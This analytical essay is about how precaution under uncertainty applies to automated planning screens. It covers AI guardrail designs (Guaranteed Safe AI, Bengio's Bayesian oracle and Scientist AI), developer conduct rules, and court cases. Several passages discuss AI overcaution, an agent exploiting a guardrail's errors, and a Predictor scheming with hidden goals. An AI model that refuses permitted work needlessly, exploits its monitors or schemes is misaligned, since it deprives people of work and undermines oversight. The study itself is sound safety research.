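### How plausible must a harm be?

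Most defenders of precaution deal with this problem by excluding far-fetched harms. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone working on the principle seems to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. They differ on how to recognise one.

The simplest proposal is to ignore any harm whose probability falls below a set floor. A floor is easy to program and would exclude the alleged loss of a billion. But it requires a probability, which people lack under deep uncertainty. Steel adds that a floor doesn't prevent the paralysis Sunstein described, because a precaution's side effects may also be probable enough to count.

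The philosopher David Resnik proposes testing whether a harm is plausible instead of how probable it is. There should be scientific arguments for the harm, such as a precedent, an analogy with a known case, or consistency with other scientific knowledge. On this view a threat can be plausible even if people think it is almost impossible, so passing the test shows only that the harm deserves consideration. The council would still have to decide how much weight to give it. For very large harms, however, some writers treat plausibility as nearly sufficient for action, so the test would almost entirely decide the case.

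For the depot, the test is to ask why one model gives 40%. If it includes a way for ice sheets to break up that the other nine leave out, and glaciologists consider it physically possible, the model should count even though no other model agrees with it. If it puts the ground two metres too low, the council should correct or discard it. Climate scientists did something similar when they checked the hot models against evidence from outside the ensemble.

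A council applying a plausibility test could demand too much evidence, as regulators did with asbestos, or so little that an unsupported claim about ice sheets would be enough to stop a depot. The test also covers only one application at a time. A hundred depots, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, have a 9.5% chance of at least one breach. A council that ignored every risk below 1% would approve them all, so any minimum threshold for single applications needs to be paired with a running total of the risk across applications.

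## How would an AI system apply such a rule?

A planning officer who doubts the 40% model can ring a glaciologist, but software that accepts or rejects a depot on its own needs a written procedure for deciding which models count, how much harm is too much, and what to compare that harm with. AI researchers have proposed such procedures for guardrails, usually ones that judge another AI's actions. The mathematics would work just as well on a planning application, but most of its guarantees would not hold.

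### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions would change the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the AI against both and produces a certificate that other people can audit. Ideally the certificate is a proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification.

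For the forty houses, the world model would represent the sea, the walls and the ground. The specification might require the yearly chance of flooding on any ground floor to stay below 0.5% until 2126, and the verifier would have to show that the scheme meets this limit. Ministers would still have a role, because Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's risk criteria, preferably after collective deliberation.

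The certificate is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out one of the ways ice sheets break up, houses can flood despite a flawless proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade world models from level 0 to level 5. An opaque simulator that has learned from data, such as an AI climate emulator, is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to have fully audited the model's causes and effects, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Engineers already write dependable models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well, but the researchers think this may be impossible for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They expect machine learning to supply those models, but warn that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

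One objection is that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model has at most a 1% chance of going wrong in each year, a proof covering 44 years holds in the real world with a probability of at least $0.99^{44}$, or about 64%. But someone has to estimate the yearly chance of error, and experts can't agree on it for sea level in 2070.

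They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This is fairly persuasive about an AI planning a cyberattack but has little bearing on ice sheets, which can do great damage whether or not anyone can predict them. Their last reply, more convincingly, is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down. A developer who has been refused can dispute a written assumption much more easily than one buried in a network's training data.

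### Where the programmes stand

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme around this design, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for instance when they balance an electricity grid. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

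The Safeguarded AI programme has since moved away from gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because commercial models were improving so fast that many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It will apply them first to cybersecurity, since software is an easier place to start because feedback comes quickly. Scientific modelling and decision support are still among the intended uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

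The other main effort is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money is for "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions and could serve as a guardrail for other AIs. The system was still being built in November 2026.

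### Keeping every theory that might be right

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit rule for turning disagreement between models into a decision. It starts with a set of *theories*, each a full account of how the data arise. Every theory has a *prior*, its probability before the data come in, and a *posterior*, its probability afterwards.

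Under the proposed rule, an AI system would discard theories that have become too implausible and then follow the most pessimistic of the rest. The rule assumes that one of the original theories is right, but the system doesn't know which. If it follows the majority, it may reject the right theory. If it always follows the theory that predicts the most harm, however implausible, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may forbid a great deal.

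To apply it, the guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. With $D$ for the data, it keeps theory $n$ if

$$P(n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(m\mid D)$$

The sum covers theory $n$ and every theory ranked above it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody has to choose. The guardrail rejects the action if the chance of harm under any theory it has kept is above a threshold $C$.

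Suppose there are four theories and $C$ is 5%.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% | 0.55/0.55 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.30/0.85 = 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.10/0.95 = 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.05/1.00 = 0.05 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.65%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. With $\alpha=0.2$, the guardrail keeps only the first two theories. The higher of their estimates is 2%, so it also allows the action. With $\alpha=0.04$, it keeps all four theories and blocks the action because the fourth theory's estimate is 40%. The decision changes at $\alpha=0.05$. At $\alpha=1$, the guardrail would use only the most likely theory, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it becomes the worst-model rule.

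The rule's guarantee depends on the choice of $\alpha$. Let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept, and let $p$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never discards the true theory, however much data arrives. As long as the true theory is retained, the highest estimate the guardrail uses is at least as high as the true chance of harm.

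The proof is short. Let $z$ be the next observation and $P(z)$ the probability that all the theories together give it. If the true theory generates the data, the average of one over its new posterior is

$$\sum_z P_{\text{true}}(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{p\,P_{\text{true}}(z)}\ \le\ \frac1p$$

So the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$, so the posterior has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta p$. If the posterior is at least $\delta p$, it is larger than $\alpha$, and the true theory passes the test because the sum in the rule can't exceed 1.

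If the four theories began with equal priors of 0.25, setting $\alpha=0.04$ would give a guarantee of about 84%. Setting $\alpha=0.2$, which allowed the action, would give only about 20%. A 95% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below 0.0125.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm. In the example this is the fourth theory, since 0.05 × 40% is larger than the other three products, so the guardrail blocks the action. The rule's guarantee requires enough independent observations from an unchanging source, so it doesn't cover tide readings from a warming sea.

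### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten ones and zeros determines which features raise its average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely and learns from each payout. A payout above a set limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, which imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. Otherwise the game lasts for up to 25 pulls. The researchers averaged their results over 10,000 games.

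With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, even with a lenient threshold, because the highest surviving estimate tended to exaggerate the danger. This led to few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories, though at some settings it produced less reward and more explosions.

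The guarantee doesn't help much in this game because it holds only when $\alpha$ is close to zero, where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee for any $\alpha$ above 0.001. At high values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

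One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. With a threshold of 10%, the machine still exploded in many games. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so even a perfect model can't make up for a threshold that someone has set too high for the number of decisions.

Refusing was also free apart from the lost reward. When a guardrail rejected all ten levers, the game simply ended.

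### Would the guarantee hold for a climate or an economy?

The guarantee for the $\alpha$ rule doesn't require the future to resemble the past, because a theory can include change. But it does require the true theory to be among the candidates, and no climate or economic model is true. If all the models leave out the same source of harm, the rule gives no protection against it. In the example, without the fourth theory, the remaining three would put the chance of harm at 5% or less, and the guardrail would allow the action at every setting of $\alpha$.

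Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it, at least for independent data from a fixed source. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and a theory that does this well can still be wrong about the harm, as the novice's fish-pond equation would have been.

The guarantee also requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. A council can't check this, because it doesn't know which theory is true, and the prior depends partly on how someone draws up the list of theories. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, so that the guardrail drops the 40% theory, which ranks fourth, and allows the action. If the first theory instead comes in twelve nearly identical versions that split its posterior of 0.55, each has about 0.046, which is less than the 40% theory's 0.05.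 The 40% theory moves up to third place, its ratio becomes 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and the guardrail blocks the action because the list included a reassuring theory twelve times. A council would have to merge the copies before applying the guardrail, as it would before taking an average.

Every pull in the game tested the theories, but the estuary provides far less information. Two theories that agree about the tides until 2050 and disagree about 2070 will keep the same relative posteriors for 24 years, whatever the gauges record. With $\alpha=0.005$, the guardrail could drop the 40% theory only after receiving data more than ten times as probable under the others. Until then, every applicant would face the same refusal. The rule seems better suited to a bank's fraud filter, where new data soon rules out a bad theory.

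Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has worked out a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. Taking the highest of many estimates also tends to select the one with the largest upward error. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which might work in a factory. At the estuary, an experienced officer could show the AI a hundred approved schemes, but nobody will know for decades which of them were safe.

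Other problems on the list are practical. Exact posteriors for realistic theories take too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the supervised agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Someone also has to restate an ordinary description of harm precisely enough to give it a probability.

### Harm compared with what?

The 2024 rule is based on the chance of harm if the action goes ahead and doesn't compare it with the chance of harm if the action is blocked. Suppose a town applies to build a sea wall that, under every theory, would cut the chance of a disastrous flood from 20% to 6%. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would reject the wall and leave the town with a 20% chance of a disastrous flood.

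*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind LawZero's Scientist AI and measures harm as an increase over abstaining. The system's core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements about the world and gets no reward for what its answers bring about. Training treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, so an objector's report on flooding in an estuary would count as something a consultant wrote, not as a fact about the estuary. Separate code, which people can audit, contains the guardrail and decides what to do with the estimates.

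For a harmful event $H$, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{go ahead})-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{abstain}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The system counts a negative $\Delta$ as zero and withholds the action if $\Delta$ reaches a set trigger. The sea wall lowers the chance of a flood, so the system allows it. Ammann gives a similar example of a specification for ARIA's tools, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

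On this scale, a tiny increase in a rare risk can count for more than a much larger increase in a common one. Going from 1% to 5% gives a $\Delta$ of about 1.65, and going from one in a million to five in a million gives 1.61, but going from 40% to 44% gives only 0.16. With a trigger of 1, the guardrail would stop an action that raises the probability from one to five in a million and allow one that raises it from 40% to 44%. Bengio and colleagues raise all probabilities below a fixed minimum to that minimum, which could prevent the guardrail from stopping the first action, but the second would still pass. The scale makes most sense when $H$ is a disaster that almost never happens without the AI's help.

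### One action and the whole system

The 2026 design applies its trigger to each query and separately limits the total increase in risk from everything the guarded system does, compared with a system that always abstains. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that small risks can add up, as with the hundred depots, so designers would have to check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

Suppose $H$ is a fatal jam on the estuary's only evacuation road during a surge, and the chance of this is 1% if nobody builds anything. Each housing scheme adds 0.02 on the logit scale, which is below the trigger of 0.05, so every scheme passes. If the effects add up, a hundred schemes add 2, which raises the chance of a jam to about 7%. A total limit of 1 would stop approvals after fifty schemes, so the fifty-first developer would be refused even if their scheme were identical to the first.

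The paper suggests dividing the total into a fixed allowance for each decision or keeping a running account, but leaves the details to future work. Neither option is purely technical, because a running account favours whoever applies early, while a small fixed allowance could mean that everyone is refused when the total had room for fifty applicants. A council should decide this openly before it starts using the screening system.

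### When refusing does harm

Comparing an action with abstention protects people only if abstaining is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the conservative option and has no consequences. They write that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining has its own risks, and that an AI that acts in the world needs a conservative default. An AI in charge of floodgates has no neutral choice, because leaving a gate open during a surge could be as damaging as closing it at the wrong time.

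The chlorine depot shows how the rule can go wrong when $H$ leaves out the harms of refusing. Suppose the trigger is 1 and the guardrail's minimum probability is 0.01%. If $H$ is a breach of the tanks, with a 5% chance if the depot goes ahead and none if it doesn't, $\Delta$ is about 6.3 and the guardrail blocks the depot. Now suppose blocking it would leave the town short of chlorine and raise the chance of a disease outbreak from 1% to 4%. If $H$ becomes "a breach or an outbreak", its chance is about 6% with the depot and 4% without it. $\Delta$ drops to 0.43, and the guardrail allows the depot even though the flood projection hasn't changed.

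Whoever defines $H$ therefore decides which side effects of a refusal count. A yes-or-no event also doesn't reflect that an outbreak might kill far more people than a breach. An expected-value rule could include that difference if someone supplied the numbers.

The guardrail also needs to project what would happen after a refusal. If the forty families refused homes at the estuary would move to another flood plain, the refusal may protect nobody. Errors that affect both projections, such as a wrong sea level, may partly cancel when the two are compared, but errors about where people would go won't.

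A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a screen releases a forecast that a district will flood, lenders may leave, the sea wall may fall into disrepair, and a flood may become more likely. The 2026 design treats the release of a forecast as an event with its own effects. Where several forecasts would each come true if released, the code must choose between them by explicit criteria, such as the least predicted harm. This matters even more for economic projections, since a widely believed forecast of falling house prices can cause prices to fall.

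### A guarantee against scheming

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper addresses a different danger, a Predictor that acquires hidden goals and underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Under the theorem, the probability that training produces such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error before training begins. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

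They argue that the share is tiny, because a disaster would require many matching errors. For example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a one in a hundred chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. They acknowledge that nobody can yet compute either number directly.

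A flood model that omits an ice-sheet process can be wrong about every application on the coast without any coordination. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes like this because it defines safety relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, and even a perfect reasoner would miss a hazard the data don't reveal. For the estuary, the theorem could offer some assurance that the AI wasn't scheming against anybody, but no assurance that its sea-level projection was correct.

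### What developers tell their models to do

Companies also publish conduct rules for the general-purpose models that people already use. Two of the most detailed are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (late-2025 version). Neither has a rule specifically for harms decades away, but both address what a model should do when it expects its task to cause harm.

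Anthropic's rules let Claude raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. If it declines, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly. It should consider how probable, severe, reversible and widespread the harm would be, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Anthropic also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, so refusing isn't automatically safe. OpenAI puts more emphasis on referring decisions to the user. Its models should keep to an agreed scope, limit side effects, and check with the user before taking costly or irreversible steps.

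Both companies are much more restrictive about a model acting on its own forecast. OpenAI bars its models from adopting goals of their own, such as enforcing the law or morality. Anthropic strongly limits Claude's freedom to intervene against harms it hasn't been asked to address, and for now practically rules out Claude reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. One of its reasons is that Claude often can't verify what people tell it or see the wider situation. Another is that all copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

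These rules mainly let a model withhold its own work, which is a weaker power than blocking somebody else. If an AI declines to draw up plans for the forty houses, the developer can hire an architect, but a developer refused permission by the council's screen can't go to another council. A model running that screen would also be following instructions when it refused an applicant, so the rules on declining would hardly apply. They would matter if a scheme met the council's threshold but the model's own forecast was worse. The most natural reading of both documents is that the model should then tell the officer and let the officer decide.

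### Should it refuse on its own forecast?

The best argument for letting an AI refuse by itself is speed. Another AI could place thousands of orders before a person had read the first, so a guardrail that only sent warnings would be useless. A refusal is also usually easier to reverse than the action it stops. And software can hold a large housebuilder and a family to the same limit, which officials under pressure might not do.

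Speed matters much less when the harm is decades away, since waiting a week for an officer makes no difference to a flood in 2070. Even if an AI agent is about to clear a forest or sign a forty-year contract, an automatic hold protects as well as a refusal, as long as someone reviews it promptly. Volume is a better argument than speed, because a council with thousands of small applications can't study each one. But a single mistaken model would also do the most widespread damage in those cases.

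The forecasts are another reason for caution, because a guardrail that acts on the highest plausible estimate would rely on the part of the forecast that the more capable language models got most wrong in the measles tests. If hundreds of councils used the same model, they would all make the same mistake, and refused applicants could not point to a different result from another council.

There is a reasonable case for letting the AI apply limits the council has published, including $\alpha$, $C$ and the definition of harm, but a much weaker one for letting it choose them, because those choices determine how much risk other people have to accept. As with the weights on flood models, the AI could refuse by itself only if every reasonable setting blocked the action. In the four-theory example, $\alpha=0.2$ allows the action and $\alpha=0.04$ blocks it, so the AI would hold the application and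 send it to an officer, along with the 40% theory and the reasons for taking it seriously.

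## How have courts judged restrictions that rest on projections?

If an officer upholds the screen's refusal and the developer loses the planning appeal, the developer can go to court. The judges will ask whether the law let the council refuse for the reason it gave, and whether the evidence could support that reason, without running a flood model of their own. No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI's refusal based on a long-range projection. The closest precedents concern officials and legislators, and the outcome has usually depended more on whether the law allowed them to be as cautious as they were than on how far ahead they looked.

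### Lobster pots and the benefit of the doubt

In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), Judge Ginsburg describes how an American agency restricted lobster fishing because of a projection about whales. The National Marine Fisheries Service licenses fishing in federal waters and has to check how that fishing affects endangered species. About 368 North Atlantic right whales are left, and they get tangled in fishing ropes. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators traced only two deaths or serious injuries to American gear. But they couldn't tell where most entanglements had happened, and one study estimated that people find fewer than half of the carcasses.

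The Service assumed that American fisheries caused half of the deaths of unknown origin and half of the deaths nobody had seen. It concluded that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, an eighth of the population. It then projected the population over five decades, using the worst case wherever the data were uncertain, and acknowledged that the results "very likely" overestimated the chance of a decline.

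The fisheries could stay open, but only under a plan to cut entanglements nearly to zero by 2030. Under the first rules, lobstermen had to use weak ropes or weak links, put more traps on each line, and keep fixed buoy lines out of a large part of the Gulf of Maine from October to January. The Service expected these rules to cost them $50 million to $90 million over six years. The lobstermen sued, lost in the district court, and won on appeal in Washington in June 2023.

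The appeal depended mostly on the meaning of "likely". Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies must use the best available data and ensure that what they authorise is "not likely" to jeopardise a protected species. Ginsburg read "likely" as more likely than not. Congress had added the word in 1979, the year after the Supreme Court applied an older, stricter wording to stop work on a $100 million dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Ginsburg reasoned that Congress says so when it wants agencies to be cautious, as it did in the Clean Air Act by requiring "an adequate margin of safety". The Service could cite only a sentence about giving species the benefit of the doubt in a 1979 congressional report, which does not have the force of law.

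Ginsburg also cited Sunstein's article on the precautionary principle and made a similar argument, that every option has a possible worst case. If the new ropes failed, the only remedy might be to close the fishery, which would eliminate thousands of jobs, and lost income often leads to ill health.

The judges thought the half-and-half split had little empirical support but might still be reasonable, and they did not decide that 46 was wrong. The problem was that the Service had announced a general policy of picking the value that implied more risk, so nobody could know what it would have picked without that policy. American courts uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made it, a principle called the *Chenery* rule after a 1943 Supreme Court case. The court therefore threw out the whale assessment for the two fisheries. It sent the fishing rules back to the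 Service but left them in force in the meantime.

The Service counted caution twice, as in the chemical depot example, and here this had legal consequences. A single explicit margin would at least have shown the judges how cautious the Service was being, though they would still have asked which statute allowed it.

"More likely than not" sets a threshold of 50%, however large the possible loss. The expected-value rule blocked the invented depot at 5%. The ten models' estimates of the chance of a breach were all 40% or lower, so no weighting of them could have justified a refusal under the word "likely". English planning policy is far more cautious. A house at its limit, a 0.5% chance of flooding each year, would more likely than not stay dry for a century, yet anything riskier fails the test. The council can cite ministers' guidance for that figure, while the Service had nothing comparable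 to cite.

### Is ignoring the unknown neutral?

In *Turning Tides*, a comment in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, Allan (2024) criticizes the ruling because the judges read two phrases of the Act in isolation. According to the same congressional report, the 1979 wording merely brought the Act into line with existing practice, and species would continue to get the benefit of the doubt. Allan also objects that the judges overrode peer-reviewed work by the agency's scientists. As the climate changes, every assessment of a species' future will be uncertain, and Allan expects agencies to have trouble defending predictive models, for example when they review offshore wind farms.

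The point about the congressional report is a good one for anyone who thinks such reports should guide judges, though American courts now give them much less weight than they once did. The worry about predictive models seems overstated, since Ginsburg wrote that the Service should use accepted scientific techniques to resolve or describe uncertainty, and that courts would defer to predictions made that way.

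A more serious problem arises when those techniques fail. Citing Frank Knight, Ginsburg accepts that under "brute uncertainty" the Service may be unable to attach even rough probabilities to the outcomes, in which case its own regulations require it to disregard the effect. But leaving unseen deaths out of the calculation amounts to assuming there were none, which favours the lobstermen just as the Service's assumption favoured the whales. The comparison with two documented deaths, which Ginsburg called a "staggering departure", has a similar weakness, since those two were only the deaths that somebody had both found and traced. The court reasoned that Congress decides who bears the risk when the effects are unknown, and that it had decided against the whales by writing "likely".

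### Polar bears, seals and the end of the century

American courts have accepted projections that reach much further than the lobster case might suggest. Under the same Act, a species is "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. In 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened because models projected that the Arctic sea ice it hunts on would keep shrinking. The listing stopped American hunters from importing trophies and required checks on federal projects that might harm the bears.

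The agency took "foreseeable" to mean 45 years, partly because projections of warming under different emissions scenarios stay fairly close together until about mid-century, so it didn't need to know which scenario would occur. Alaska and several hunting groups sued, arguing among other things that "likely" should mean a probability of at least 67%, as in the IPCC's reports. The appeals court in Washington, which later ruled for the lobstermen, upheld the listing in 2013. It found that the agency had never adopted the IPCC's definition and that the challengers were mostly offering competing views about science and policy.

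The way the agency handled its weakest evidence also helped. One of its models of the bear population was a prototype that drew on a single expert's judgement. The agency acknowledged this and used the model only to confirm the general direction of the other evidence.

The bearded seal case went further. In 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service listed a Pacific population of the seals as threatened under the Endangered Species Act because it projected that the ice on which they give birth and moult would largely disappear by the end of the century. Oil companies and Alaska objected, and in 2014 a district judge struck down the listing, partly on the grounds that the projections after 2050 were too speculative and the Service had no figure for how many seals would be lost. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored the listing in 2016. The court found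 that the Service had explained why the models varied more after 2050 and how it had dealt with that. It held that the Act did not require the Service to say how many seals would die, or when.

Ginsburg also cites the seal case, among other authorities, for reading "likely" as more likely than not. Under the same definition, the agency therefore won the seal case with a projection to 2100 but lost the lobster case with an estimate of deaths that had mostly already happened. It had argued in the seal case that its models, read straightforwardly, showed the ice disappearing, whereas in the lobster case it admitted to reading its models pessimistically.

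The seal case is of limited use to a council because the listing depended on the direction of change, which the models agreed about, and hardly at all on the amount. The same reasoning would support refusing houses whose floors are two metres too low, but it gives much less support for a refusal over ten centimetres.

### How far judges defer to a model

Judges usually defer to agencies on technical predictions, and this deference can protect optimistic projections as easily as pessimistic ones. The leading American case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which involved a projection far longer than any climate model's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release no radiation. The Supreme Court upheld this and held that judges should be most deferential when an agency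 makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation.

Deference to an agency's predictions is separate from deference to its reading of the law. The fisheries agency sought deference to its reading of the law when it argued that it could handle uncertain data as it liked because the Act did not mention such data. American courts used to accept many arguments like this under a doctrine called *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what "likely" means and give an agency latitude only in determining whether something is likely.

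That latitude has limits. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to class MDI, an industrial chemical, as a high-risk pollutant. The agency had used a general model of how pollutants spread through the air, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and how MDI behaves. A council that used a climate model with grid squares 100 kilometres wide to judge a single street would be open to the same objection.

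English judges are similarly reluctant to second-guess a regulator's science. Nigel Mott trapped about 600 salmon a year in the Severn Estuary until 2012, when the Environment Agency limited him to 30 to protect the stock of the River Wye. He disputed the Agency's estimate of how many of his fish came from the Wye, and a High Court judge agreed that the evidence could not rationally support the limit. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2016, reasoning that courts should allow regulators extra latitude on technical and predictive questions. Mott still won compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the limit had put an excessive burden on one person and that the Agency had not properly considered his livelihood.

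The developer at the estuary is in much the same position. A challenge to the flood model would probably fail if the council had any respectable expert support for it. The developer might have a better chance arguing that the council never considered how a refusal would affect the applicant.

### Germany's emergency brake

A German case from the pandemic comes closest to an automatic block. Under a federal law of April 2021, restrictions began in any city or district two days after its seven-day rate of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. A household could then meet only one other person, plus that person's young children, and people had to stay at home from ten at night until five in the morning, with some exceptions. The restrictions ended after the rate had been below 100 for five working days in a row, and no official decided when they began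 or ended. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both measures that November, in an order summarised in its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021).

The trigger was a measured rate, so anyone could look up the figure for their district and check whether the rule and its curfew applied, without trusting a forecast. The justification for the limit of 100 did depend on expectations, because parliament wanted to interrupt exponential growth before it overwhelmed the hospitals. But parliament formed those expectations once, in public, rather than relying on a fresh forecast for each district. That was sensible given how badly epidemic models performed when case numbers were changing direction.

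How closely the court examines parliament's view of a danger depends on the subject, the interests at stake and how much anyone can reliably know. Its review ranges from checking only for evident errors to examining the substance in detail. When a law seriously restricts basic rights, the state may not, in principle, simply resolve factual doubts against the people it restricts. But when life urgently needs protection and the science is still tentative, parliament's assessment need only be "tenable" on the information available. The court allowed this latitude because parliament's democratic legitimacy makes parliament responsible for deciding between very important interests under uncertainty.

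The court attached conditions to this latitude. It checked that parliament had assigned the Robert Koch Institute, a public body, to collect and publish the data, that a committee had heard experts, and that the disagreements had been open to public debate. It also put its own factual questions to outside scientific organisations. Experts had disagreed about how the pandemic would develop, but nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was minimal.

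The court also considered how long the restrictions lasted. The law expired on 30 June, so no restriction could last much longer than two months, and in practice all were shorter. The measures applied only where infections were high, with exceptions for work, emergencies and childcare. Even so, the court warned that extensive curfews are an option only in extreme danger.

The Federal Constitutional Court also rejected the complaint that a self-executing law deprived people of legal protection, so a rule is not unlawful in Germany merely because it takes effect without an official's decision. But the estuary screen lacks most of what made the German law acceptable. Its trigger would be a projected depth in 2070, which nobody can look up, and a refusal would remain in force even if the water did not rise.

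### Europe: cautious, but not about conjecture

European Union law starts from the opposite presumption to that in the lobster case, because the EU's treaties name the precautionary principle as a basis for environmental policy and its courts also apply it to health. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), from 2002. Farmers were adding small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people.

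The court upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin even though nobody had proved that the feared harm would occur. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The court held that public authorities don't have to wait until a risk is fully proven or people fall ill. But they can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that no scientific evidence supports. They also can't require producers to show zero risk, because no producer could do so.

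Under the judgment, political institutions decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and scientists assess, as thoroughly as they can, whether the risk reaches that level. The institutions may depart from their scientists' advice, but they must give reasons backed by evidence at least as good as the advice. The court allowed this because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks the public should bear.

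The test for a hypothetical risk is close to Resnik's test for a plausible harm, and the depot's 40% model would pass or fail both on the same grounds. Where several models are plausible, the council could lean towards the one that predicts the worst outcome, but the American fisheries agency could not. Each court looked to the law it was applying to decide how cautious a regulator should be, and neither found a general answer.

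### Washington turns against the worst case

The White House has since made the lobster ruling part of federal science policy. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). Its examples of misleading science include the whale projection and agencies' use of RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway that England's flood maps use and climate modellers are now retiring.

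Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". Some summaries treat this as a ban on worst-case scenarios, but the second exception could cover almost anything an agency wanted to study. It is also unclear whether the restriction applies only to assumptions that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary. An agency that planned sea walls around a 5% risk might argue that sea walls are meant to protect against unlikely floods.

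Other parts of the order would help someone challenge a model. Agencies must document how uncertainty carries through their models, state the assumptions that matter, and, as far as practicable, publish the models behind influential findings, including the source code. Contractors should follow the same rules where practicable, which could include a company that built an automated screen. But agencies do not have to disclose the risk models they use to guide enforcement or choose its targets, which are among the models most likely to single people out.

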